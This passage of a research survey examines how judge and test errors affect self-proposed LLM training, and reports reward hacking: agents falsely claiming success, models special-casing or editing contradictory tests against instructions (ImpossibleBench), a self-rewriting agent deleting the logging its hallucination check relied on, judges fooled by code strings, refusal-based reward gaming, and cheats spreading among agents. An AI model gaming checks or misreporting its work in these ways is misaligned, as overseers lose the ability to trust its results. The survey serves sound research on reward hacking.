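For example, one first-round test gave 3 as the expected output for the number of whole minutes in 3,781 seconds. The second-round model gave 61, and the third-round model gave the correct answer, 63. So the pair can correct some of its errors without outside help, although almost half the expected outputs on the easier benchmark were still wrong at the end.

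Lin and colleagues also combined the tests from the first- and second-round models, accepting only programs that passed both. This raised accuracy from 51.01% to 51.12% on MBPP and from 40.65% to 40.68% on LiveCodeBench. Gains this small would be expected if successive versions of a model share most of their errors.

CURE, the system in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also trains one model to write both programs and tests, but each training problem comes with trusted tests from outside the model. These determine which of the model's 16 programs are correct. If a generated test accepts every correct program, it earns a point for each wrong program it rejects. If it rejects any correct program, it loses a point for each wrong program it accepts.

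Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are right. A test that passes those 6 and fails 8 of the 10 wrong ones earns 8 points. A test that passes everything or rejects everything earns nothing, so the model can't earn points simply by being lenient or strict. When tests were instead rewarded only for passing the right programs, wrong programs passed valid tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full reward.

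CURE raised the accuracy of generated tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points for two models on five benchmarks. But it relies on trusted tests for about 4,500 contest problems, and newly invented tasks have none. A designer could train the test writer on old problems and then use it on new ones. Wang, Yang and colleagues took a step in that direction by using a trained 4-billion-parameter test writer as the only source of reward for a separate 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model improved about as much as it did with trusted tests.

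### What running a program settles

*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, uses one model to propose and solve tasks, but Python determines the answers. In one type of task, the proposer writes a program and an input, Python runs them and records the output, and the solver has to predict that output. In the other two types, the solver has to find a missing input or write a missing program. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds.

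Execution guarantees that the program runs and that the label is its output. The label stays the same even if all the solver's answers agree on a different output. The prediction tasks also contain no instruction to misread, because the program itself is the question. But most self-proposed tasks begin as a sentence, and execution can't show whether a program does what the sentence describes.

*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, which often predicted that Python would round 54.5 to 55. Python rounds exact halves to the nearest even number, here 54. The model made this kind of error in 61% of its answers to such questions. Practice with answers from Python reduced the rates of this error and a similar one about division to between 4% and 19%.

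The team then trained the model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". In each task, the model wrote a sentence describing a calculation, a program to perform it and an input, and the solver saw only the sentence and the input. On all 431 tasks that the team could check in the first round, the executed program gave the misread answer. After practice with these answers as labels, the model gave the right answer at most 3% of the time. Chauhan and colleagues point out that their design nearly guarantees this result, since they had taught the model to write such programs. Still, Python ran all of these programs correctly, including the misreading the model had written into them.

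*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) replaces tests with formal verification, which can rule out errors on inputs that the tests don't cover. But even a proof that a solution is correct doesn't show that the problem is worth practising on. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which applies self-play to formal mathematics, the invented problems got worse over long runs when the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's performance.

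### Agents that declare themselves finished

Judge and solver are closest when the agent decides, during the attempt, that it has finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks in simulated houses. The agent sees only camera images, receives no confirmation that its actions worked, and must end with a report such as "success" or "open". A program compares the report with the simulator's hidden state.

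Claude Sonnet 4 falsely reported success on 69.9% of the tasks, more than three times as many as it both completed and reported correctly. GPT-5.4 did so on 54.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 24.6%. For the ten models that the team examined most closely, 65% to 88% of false success reports came after the agent had made no measurable progress. Few were near misses, such as a cup at the edge of a shelf. Chen, Fang and colleagues can't tell whether the agents misjudged the situation or used the report to end the attempt, but a training system that relied on these reports would reward both.

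Other models instead reached the goal without reporting it. InternVL3.5-38B, an open model, reached the goal in 399 tasks (39.9%), but in 201 of them it used up its steps without reporting. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal about as often, in 40.4% of tasks, but it completed and correctly reported 37.1%, compared with 17.4% for InternVL. An agent's skill at a task is therefore a poor guide to whether it can tell that the task is done.

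More information about the agent's movements helped some models much more than others. When the team added signals for a blocked path and an object out of reach, Gemini's rate of completed and correctly reported tasks rose by 13.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its rate of correct completions rose by only 0.9 points, partly because it more often ran out of steps without reporting.

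### Does a separate judge help?

Chauhan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a separate judge can correct a model's error. They taught a model to misread "at most", then had it practise with a judge in place of the answer key. The judge's answers came from programs written by the original model, which hadn't been taught the error and stayed fixed throughout. After three rounds, the practising model's share of right answers had risen from 3–5% to between 23% and 58% in four runs, and one run reached 88% after six rounds. This is close to the best case, because the team knew that the judge was free of the error. A designer who picks a second model usually doesn't know which misconceptions it shares with the first. The experiment also can't show how much keeping the judge fixed contributed.

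Even an accurate judge doesn't always lead to learning. The team had also taught the model to count from zero when asked for the "k-th smallest" number in a list. The separate key was right on 395 of 428 such tasks, but the solver almost never was, and the system trains only on tasks the solver gets right one to seven times out of eight. The error barely changed in one six-round run, and in another it declined only after a slow start.

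A separate judge can also evaluate only the tasks it receives. As the model unlearned its misreading of "at most", it began to make a new mistake. When a list didn't contain the limit, it counted the nearest number above the limit. Only 4 of the proposers' 10,924 tasks were of this kind, so practice could hardly correct the mistake. When the team asked for such tasks, the proposer with the misreading wrote none among the 2,061 tasks they could check, while 27% of the original model's tasks qualified. The training that introduced the misreading had used only lists containing the limit, which may explain some of the difference.

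Using several models as judges doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites work showing that panels of language models make correlated errors, because their training is similar in some respects and the same stylistic features mislead them.

How a judge works may matter as much as which model it is. If a judge solves the problem before seeing the agent's answer, and passes only an exact match, it can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. For a judge examined in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), that limit was 7%, but the judge passed 72% of wrong answers when it could see them. Seeing the answers must have caused most of those errors, since the judge could solve nearly all the problems itself. Solving first gives less protection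 in self-proposed practice, where the proposer looks for problems at the limit of the solver's ability. If the judge is no better than the solver and fails half of these problems, its false-positive rate could be as high as 50%.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions after being trained to do so. An untrained judge can contradict itself. In an example from *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a solver answered 54 to a counting problem whose correct answer was 48. The judge marked 54 as incorrect, recalculated the answer as 54, and concluded in its feedback that the solver had been right.

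## Which detector errors do the most harm in training?

False positives usually do more harm than false negatives when an agent practises on hard tasks, because most of its attempts fail and the detector could wrongly pass any of them. False negatives matter more once the agent usually succeeds. The most harmful errors are false positives that follow a pattern, because the agent can learn to trigger them.

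### Why precision falls on hard tasks

Let s be the agent's true success rate on a task, r the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate. Out of all attempts, the detector correctly passes a share s × r and wrongly passes a share (1 − s) × f, so:

precision = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × f)

In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured a recall of 69.7% and a false-positive rate of 15.4% for a vision-language judge on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. The table shows what those rates imply for tasks of different difficulty.

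| True success rate | Correct passes per 1,000 attempts | False passes per 1,000 attempts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 349 | 77 | 82% |
| 10% | 70 | 139 | 33% |
| 1% | 7 | 152 | 4% |
| 0% (infeasible task) | 0 | 154 | 0% |

A pass from this judge multiplies the odds that an attempt succeeded by its recall divided by its false-positive rate (r/f), or about 4.5. About 82% of passes are therefore correct when half of all attempts succeed, but only about 4% are when 1% succeed. To reach 90% precision on tasks with a 10% success rate, the judge would need a false-positive rate below 1% at the same recall. A proposer that favours hard or infeasible tasks therefore fills the training data with false passes, even if the judge is just as accurate on those tasks.

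In practice, the judge may well be less accurate on harder tasks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a verifier that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. If the AndroidWorld judge's recall were half as high on tasks with a 10% success rate, its precision on them would fall from 33% to 20%.

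### One wrong verdict among eight

For an agent that imitates passed attempts, precision is simply the share of good examples. Many newer systems instead use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. The detector gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and the attempt's advantage is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the change grows with the size of the advantage.

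Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at an infeasible task. If the detector fails all eight, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing, which is the right outcome. If the detector passes one attempt by mistake, the mean reward is 0.125 and the population standard deviation is about 0.33, so the passed attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each. Training then strongly reinforces one failure and slightly discourages the other seven attempts, one of which might have correctly reported that the task was impossible.

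At the AndroidWorld judge's false-positive rate, at least one of the eight attempts would wrongly pass 74% of the time if the errors were independent. This does lasting damage if the judge keeps passing the same kind of failure, because the updates add up. If every failure is equally likely to pass, the updates point in different directions and largely cancel over many groups.

A false negative moves the agent away from a valid solution. If all eight attempts succeed and the detector rejects one, the rejected attempt gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38. Which error does more harm therefore depends partly on how often the agent succeeds. With the AndroidWorld rates, false positives outnumber false negatives whenever the true success rate is below about 34%.

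### When random errors only slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors affect GRPO. In large groups, the average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by

(r − f) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the detector's verdicts. The difference r − f is called Youden's index. If it is positive, the agent learns to succeed more often. At zero it learns nothing useful, and below zero it learns to fail. The AndroidWorld judge has an index of 0.54, so an agent could in theory improve even on tasks where only 4% of the passes are real, provided the errors are random.

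The team tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changing the correct verdicts. They used groups of eight attempts and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

| Youden's index | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
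| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The two settings with an index of 0.3 show that false positives did more harm here, and the formula suggests why. When the agent succeeds 13% of the time, a detector that makes only false negatives passes about 4% of attempts, so σ is small and each pass has a large effect. A detector that makes only false positives passes about 74%, so the real successes are hard to distinguish from the failures that also pass. In groups of eight, the difference is smaller than the formula implies because a group with no passes provides no training signal.

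If the agent succeeds more than half the time, the formula reverses the ranking of these two detectors. Rad and colleagues' theory also predicts that false negatives slow the last stage of learning, so that the agent's remaining failure rate shrinks in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t², where t is training time.

Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast the agent learns but not where it ends up, as long as the index is positive. Later evidence is less encouraging. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this directly on school mathematics, and two small models still scored lower with noisy verdicts after a large increase in attempts per problem. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that noise lowers the final success rate when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Many systems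 include such a penalty, and Rad and colleagues also find that it makes the end point depend on the index.

### How much noise can training tolerate?

In some experiments, wrong verdicts did surprisingly little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and sometimes reversed every verdict in a group. With 20% of groups reversed, its average test score stayed within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% it reached with correct verdicts. With 30% reversed, the score fell by about 2 points. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, so the true losses could be greater.

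Reversing the detector's verdicts for a whole group of attempts reverses all the group's advantages. If this happens with probability p, the average update is 1 − 2p times the correct one, so at p = 20% it keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Errors on individual attempts did more damage. Reversing the verdicts on only 10% of attempts, chosen separately, lowered the model's best score from 90.0% to 86.4%.

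Plesner and colleagues also generated these errors anew each time the model was given a problem. They did not simulate errors that repeat in every round, as happens when a generated test is based on a misreading of its task.

The team did try two real judges, which predicted from the code whether it would pass each test. The model's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the model's score then fell to 65.2% while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges had recall above 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision. This is consistent with false positives doing more harm than false negatives, although the team did only one run with each judge and the judges differed in other ways.

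Tolerance of wrong verdicts also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi report that one Qwen model learned mathematics almost as well when the verdicts on 40% of questions were reversed (72.0% against 75.9%), while a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%.

### Errors the agent can learn

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors that follow a pattern. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an accurate checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. They then built specific mistakes into the checker.

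Patterned false negatives mostly delayed learning. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to repeat English words in a way that the language detector misclassified. Both then improved at arithmetic. A model can get past this kind of false negative if it has another acceptable way to answer, but it learns nothing in a subject where the checker rejects every answer.

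Patterned false positives were much worse. When the checker accepted roughly correct answers, by about step 50 of 500 nearly all wrong answers were passing. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so the models stopped improving. A checker that accepted rough answers on only one side of the true value led to even lower accuracy, especially for OLMo, although it initially passed fewer wrong answers.

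The team also made the checker pass any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. When it was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the accurate checker. A model can add "Certainly" to a correct calculation without changing the rest. But rewarding "python" taught the model to write Python-like code and make up the code's output, instead of doing the step-by-step arithmetic that had worked.

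Egashira and colleagues tried many other phrases and found that the most important factors were how often the model already used the phrase and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Among phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers, common ones caused collapse, while rare ones usually faded before the model could exploit them. A designer who knows only the detector's initial error rates can't distinguish these cases.

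Using the accurate checker for one step in ten turned most stalls into delays, but preventing collapse required using it for half the steps. Self-proposed tasks have no such checker, though a designer could mix in some human-written tasks that have one.

False negatives can also do harm when they are common. *TinyV* (2025) examines a mathematics dataset whose checker often rejected correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, mostly with unexpected language, formatting or notation. Correcting these wrong rejections during training raised the final score from 51.8% to 54.5%. That difference is far smaller than the collapses caused by false positives.

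### ZeroGUI and the agent's own words

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how a judge's errors affect an agent that trains on computer tasks written by another model. GPT-4o wrote the tasks ten at a time, given a screenshot of a desktop in a random starting state and some example tasks. It produced more than 4,000, and the team used 725 of them to train the agent, UI-TARS-7B, by GRPO with 64 attempts per task.

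The judge was Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open vision-language model. Its input included the task and every screenshot from the attempt, but not what the agent had written. The system ran the judge four times and passed the attempt only if all four verdicts were "success".

Yang and colleagues compared judging methods by labelling a sample of attempts by hand and training a separate agent with each method. They tested these agents on tasks from three OSWorld applications, using the benchmark's own checks. The false-passes column, calculated from precision and recall, shows how many failed attempts each judge passes for every 100 real successes in the sample.

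| What the judge sees | Precision | Recall | False passes per 100 real successes | Agent's test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's words | 44.3% | 74.5% | 94 | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 53 | 25.6% |
| All screenshots, four unanimous verdicts | 61.5% | 51.1% | 32 | 27.2% |

The judge had the highest recall when it was shown the agent's words, but training with it produced the worst of the three agents. Hiding the words and requiring unanimity lost about 23 correct passes per 100 real successes but removed 62 false ones. Each of these two changes improved the agent by only 1.6 points, which could be partly chance, since repeated tests of the same agent on the full benchmark varied by about a point. The combined gain of 3.2 points is more convincing, and the precision calculation predicts a gain for an agent that usually fails.

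Voting had a limited effect because the judge tended to make the same mistakes on each vote. If the four verdicts had been independent, requiring them to be unanimous would have cut recall from 62% to about 14%. Instead, recall fell only to 51%, and most of the false passes remained.

### What deliberately infeasible tasks did

GPT-4o also wrote some infeasible tasks, for which the right response was to declare failure. When Yang and colleagues left these out of training, the agent recognised 22.1% of infeasible test tasks in the three applications, down from 41.3% with them included. Its success rate on feasible tasks was also slightly lower, at 24.2% compared with 25.4%.

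These tasks reduced the agent's overconfidence but didn't remove it. The table shows results on all 369 OSWorld tasks, 30 of which are infeasible. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Stage | All tasks | Feasible tasks | Infeasible tasks (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.7% | 11.3% | 90% |
| After practice on invented tasks | 18.2% | 14.7% | 58% |
| After further practice on the test tasks | 20.2% | 15.8% | 70% |

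In the last stage the agent practised on the test tasks themselves, with the judge's verdicts instead of the official checks, so the second row is the better measure of what it learned from invented tasks. The agent improved on feasible tasks but became much worse at recognising infeasible ones, so its overall score barely changed. Yang and colleagues suggest that false passes may have made the agent overconfident, or that the judge had too little information about the software to identify impossible tasks.

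Tasks that are infeasible by accident are harder to deal with, because nobody knows to reward the agent for declaring failure. ZeroGUI drops tasks on which the judge passes none of the 64 attempts, which would remove all infeasible tasks if the judge made no false passes. But with a false-positive rate of 2% and independent errors, the judge would pass at least one of the 64 attempts on 73% of infeasible tasks. The filter would keep those tasks, and every pass on them would be false.

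### Earlier evidence from games

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with an older kind of detector. This kind turns a video and an instruction into lists of numbers and rewards the agent according to how similar the lists are. They tested two such detectors in three games, which also gave the agent their own rare rewards.

Agents that received similarity rewards scored lower in all three games than agents with no extra reward. On average, they scored 41% and 49% lower than agents that received a bonus for seeing something new. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to fetch a key, but it also earned similarity rewards for falling off cliffs. The models gave high scores to videos played backwards and to instructions with "do not" added, so they were often responding to the right objects and words even when the relation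 between them was wrong.

The team also simulated each error separately. They either removed a percentage of the correct rewards or gave a reward a tenth of the normal size in the same percentage of irrelevant situations. The false rewards did more harm than the missing ones. But irrelevant situations greatly outnumber correct ones in these games, so equal percentages probably meant many more false positives than false negatives. The experiment shows what happens when failures are common, not whether a single false positive does more harm than a single false negative.

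Their remedy, BiMI, gives a fixed reward only once per instruction, when the similarity is above a strict threshold, and reduces the reward for instructions that seem to be fulfilled very often. In Minigrid, a navigation game, this raised the two systems' scores from 12.4 to 37.5 and from 19.4 to 33.6. In Crafter, a survival game, it lowered them, because the agent has to drink and eat repeatedly and BiMI reduced the reward for doing so. BiMI alone did worse than the novelty bonus in every game, but combining the two gave the best results in Minigrid and *Montezuma's Revenge*.

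### Correcting for known error rates

If a designer knows r and f, a simple formula can remove the average effect of random errors:

corrected reward = (verdict − f) / (r − f)

With the AndroidWorld rates, a pass counts as 1.56 and a fail as −0.28, so actual successes average 1 and actual failures 0. GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels this correction if the designer applies it to the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore correct the advantages after this normalization. They estimated the error rates of existing reward models from data and gained up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code over the same models without correction.

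The correction assumes that the detector is equally likely to pass any failure. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a related method failed even with the true error rates, because the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes. They found no test of either method against false positives that an agent can learn to trigger. The correction also needs error rates that are accurate for the current tasks. If the proposer moves from phone settings to online shopping, both r and f may change, and measuring them again requires human labels.

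### How errors change the curriculum

The proposer sees the judge's pass rate, not the true success rate. With the AndroidWorld judge, the two are related by

pass rate = 15.4% + 0.543 × true success rate

The judge therefore marks about 15% of attempts at an impossible task as successes, and about 70% of attempts at a task the agent has mastered. Both tasks can seem worth practising. In Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate. If this judge replaced Python there, an impossible task would give the proposer an average reward of about 0.85 over many attempts, more than any task the agent could do.

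Rules based on a few attempts, such as Daedalus's cut-offs of three passes and eight failures, have the same weakness. With the AndroidWorld rates, those cut-offs would identify a mastered task only 34% of the time and an impossible one only 26% of the time, though Daedalus's own judge is considerably more accurate.

Aiming for tasks that the agent completes about half the time is safer. The judge's precision is much higher on those tasks, and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that learning is fastest at that success rate. The bias in the measured pass rate shifts the target only moderately, since a task measured at 50% would really be at 64%.

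False passes do further damage in systems such as OMNI-EPIC, which build on earlier successes. If 82% of passes are correct at each stage and the errors are independent, the chance that five successive passes are all correct is about 37%. The task proposer may also stop offering practice in skills that the detector wrongly passed.

False failures have the opposite effect. If the judge consistently misses one kind of success, such as a setting that changes without any visible sign, the agent appears unable to do those tasks. The proposer then simplifies them or moves on to something else, and the agent never builds on a skill it already has. This mistake may last longer than a false pass, which can come to light when later tasks that depend on the missing skill keep failing. Once the proposer abandons a kind of task, no new attempts can reveal that the judge was wrong.

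## How do agents come to satisfy the detector instead of the task?

An agent can learn to satisfy the detector without knowing anything about it, because training reinforces any behavior that passes, including failures that the detector misclassifies as successes. Capable language models can also cheat deliberately, by working out how a check operates and breaking an instruction in order to pass it.

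An agent can learn to cause a detector's errors only if they depend on what the agent does. Suppose a detector checks whether a cup is standing on a shelf, and it wrongly passes 5% of failures because the lighting in the simulated kitchen sometimes flickers. Nothing the agent does makes a flicker more likely, so it can't learn to cause one. But if a cup held in front of the shelf looks to the detector like a cup standing on it, the agent can learn to hold the cup there.

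Deliberate cheating is harder to establish, because the same action can be a habit from training or a response to the situation. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers tell the agent the rule and vary what it knows about the check. People set the tasks in nearly all the documented cases of either kind, so these cases show what a detector's weaknesses can lead to, but not how often this happens when a proposer writes the tasks.

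### How a rare false pass becomes the usual result

Suppose an agent practises the cup task and then imitates the attempts that the detector passes. At first, it puts the cup on the shelf in 10% of attempts, happens to stop with the cup held in front of the shelf in 1%, and fails in other ways in 89%. The detector passes only 70% of the successes because the arm often blocks the view. It also passes 95% of the attempts that end with the cup held in front of the shelf and 5% of the other failures.

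If the agent exactly reproduces the mix of attempts that passed, each behaviour changes in every round by

new share = old share × its pass rate / overall pass rate

| Rounds of training | Cup on the shelf | Cup held in front | Ordinary failures | Detector's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 89% | 12% |
| 2 | 81% | 15% | 4% | 71% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 0% | 78% |
| 10 | 32% | 68% | 0% | 87% |
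| 15 | 9% | 91% | 0% | 93% |

The agent improves at the task in the first two rounds. It then gets steadily worse, and by round 15 it succeeds less often than before training, even though the pass rate has risen the whole time. The detector hasn't changed, but its false-positive rate has gone from 6% to 95%. Before training, most failures were of the ordinary kind, which the detector usually caught.

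The held cup takes over because the detector passes it more often than a real success. If the detector passed both 95% of the time, there would still be one held cup for every ten real successes, and held cups would level off at 9% of attempts. By rejecting real successes, false negatives can therefore make a false positive much more harmful.

In real training, agents also discover new behaviours, and a trick that is easier than the task can spread faster than this, as rough answers did in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

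### Higher rewards for worse answers

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far reward and correctness can diverge in models that take both images and text. They used existing safety benchmarks to build tasks that each pair an image with a question. The model should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models of four sizes on reference answers, most of them to harmless questions, then trained the models with GRPO.

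The simplest reward depended almost entirely on whether the model refused. On a risky question, refusing earned 3 points and answering lost 3. On a harmless one, answering earned 1.5 points and refusing lost 1.5. A model that can't tell the two apart does better by refusing if more than a third of the questions are risky. In the main training set, 234 of 649 questions (36%) were risky, so refusing everything earned slightly more than answering everything.

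A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as the reference for correctness. It compared responses from before and after this training on a scale from 0 to 10 and labelled reward hacking, such as refusing a harmless question or giving a stock refusal whatever the image showed. With the smallest model and the simplest reward, the reward kept rising while response quality fell to 0.98 points below the starting model's. The table shows the share of responses labelled as reward hacking.

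| What the reward checks | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model refused | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Also words shared with a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Also words for objects in the image | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but under the simplest reward even the largest gave a worse response than its starting version 54.9% of the time. Comparing the response with a reference answer helped at every size. Checking for objects in the image made the results slightly worse, probably because a model can earn those points by naming objects without using them to answer the question.

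In a separate test with questions about charts, a reward based only on the answer's format rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists a related shortcut among the common patterns in such models, in which the model ignores the image and guesses from the wording of the question. A detector that checks only the final answer will pass every correct guess.

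These rates don't show how common reward hacking is in ordinary training, because the team deliberately made the simplest reward lopsided. The reference is also a model and can make mistakes. This matters most for the chart questions, where adding a model judge that checked whether the response was based on the image lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. The same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, served as the judge during training and later measured the hacking.

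Yao and colleagues argue that training created new failures, because hacking was more common among responses that scored higher than the starting model's response to the same question. But the starting model's response could also have been bad. The drop in average quality is better evidence because it compares the trained model with the starting model directly.

### Exploiting the evidence and the judge's reading of it

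OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an experiment with DeepMind in which a simulated robot was trained to grasp objects. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked closer to the goal. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the robot trained on its predictions. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object when it wasn't.

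Trial and error is enough to explain what OpenAI's post describes as tricking the evaluators. The robot only needed to reach the position once by chance and receive a high reward for it. The detector here was people, so this weakness isn't limited to models. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. That worked for one task whose weakness the team had already seen, but a system that invents its own tasks may need a different visual cue for each one.

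An agent can also exploit how a judge reads text. A simple way is to end with a confident claim, which some judges credit too much, and training can produce much more extreme forms of exploitation. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case on tasks that human annotators wrote for a simulated smartphone. Its verifier compares the agent's changes to the phone with the steps an annotator recorded. Where the wording can vary, as in an email, a language model judges whether the agent's version is equivalent to the annotator's.

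In the benchmark's search tasks, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live, the only recorded step is the final message to the user, so the verdict depended largely on how the language model rated that message. An agent trained with the verifier as its reward learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex strings of code. The published example contains no meaningful information, but the language model could not handle it and passed it.

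The team then had the judge also check the style of the agent's text, using the same style check for every task. In later experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking. The team gives no figures for how often the exploit occurred. It's unclear how long the fix would last, because an agent that trains for longer could find another kind of text that passes both checks.

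### When the test contradicts the task

An agent can exploit a flawed test without knowing what is in it. In OMNI-EPIC's cube-pushing task, for example, a robot could have passed by driving into the target zone without the cube. A language model that can read the test has more ways to exploit it, and *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models use them.

ImpossibleBench took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and used Claude Sonnet 4 to make the tests contradict the instructions. Some tests required one wrong output, and others contained two requirements that could not both be met honestly. In the main experiments, the instructions told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to write code just to pass it, so any pass on these tasks is cheating.

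The models could read and edit the tests, and many of them cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the bug-fixing tasks with one wrong output and 54% of those with contradictory requirements. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the contradictory ones. On short programming problems with one wrong output, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

One method was special-casing, in which the code recognises the test's input and returns the required output without solving the problem. On bug-fixing tasks with one wrong output, the OpenAI models mostly cheated this way. The Claude models more often edited the tests, although their instructions forbade it.

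On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under the strictest. The loosest version told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests. It couldn't do both, so a model that special-cased the tests was arguably still following one of the instructions. Cheating under the strict instructions is much clearer evidence that a model will break a rule to pass.

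Many models also seem to cheat partly because they have no other way to finish. When Zhong and colleagues let agents report a faulty task and end the attempt, cheating on the contradictory bug-fixing tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating fell much less. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero but made the models worse at the unaltered tasks.

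Zhong and colleagues didn't train any of these models, so the cheating came from what the models had already learned. Practice on self-proposed tasks could reinforce it. VerifierBench showed that tests written by models often reject every valid attempt. If such a test requires a particular wrong output, only an attempt that produces that output can earn a reward. A filter that removes tasks no agent passes will catch the faulty test only if no agent cheats. Once an agent cheats successfully, the task looks difficult but possible, which is what many proposers aim for.

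### Removing what the detector relies on

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that improves by rewriting its own program. The system scores each new version, archives those that can still edit code, and chooses the parents of later versions from the archive. In one experiment, the designers wanted the agent to stop hallucinating tool use, which means writing as if it had run a tool when it had not. Their check relied on markers that the agent's program logged when it used a tool. One version of the agent removed this logging, so the check could no longer detect the hallucinations and the version scored well without solving the problem.

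Exploits such as deleting a few lines of logging were more common when the designers did not hide the check from the agent. This suggests that knowing about the check contributed, though the deletion could have been an accident. In the main coding experiments, the model that suggested improvements could read the benchmark's private tests, but the team found no solutions copied from those tests when they inspected the logs and program changes.

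A false score can also affect later versions. Under the selection rule in the main experiments, a version that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20%, if both have the same number of descendants. The effect is the same as in the cup example, except that selection acts on whole programs instead of single attempts.

### How one accepted cheat spreads

A cheat can also spread without training if other agents can see that it passed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with a total of 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench problems with a faulty test. Every agent's instructions forbade special-casing and told it to abort and explain if it could not complete the task as specified.

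Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions, labelled "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence explaining that submissions would be accepted if they passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone who saw that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record but not the sentence.

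Once a cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
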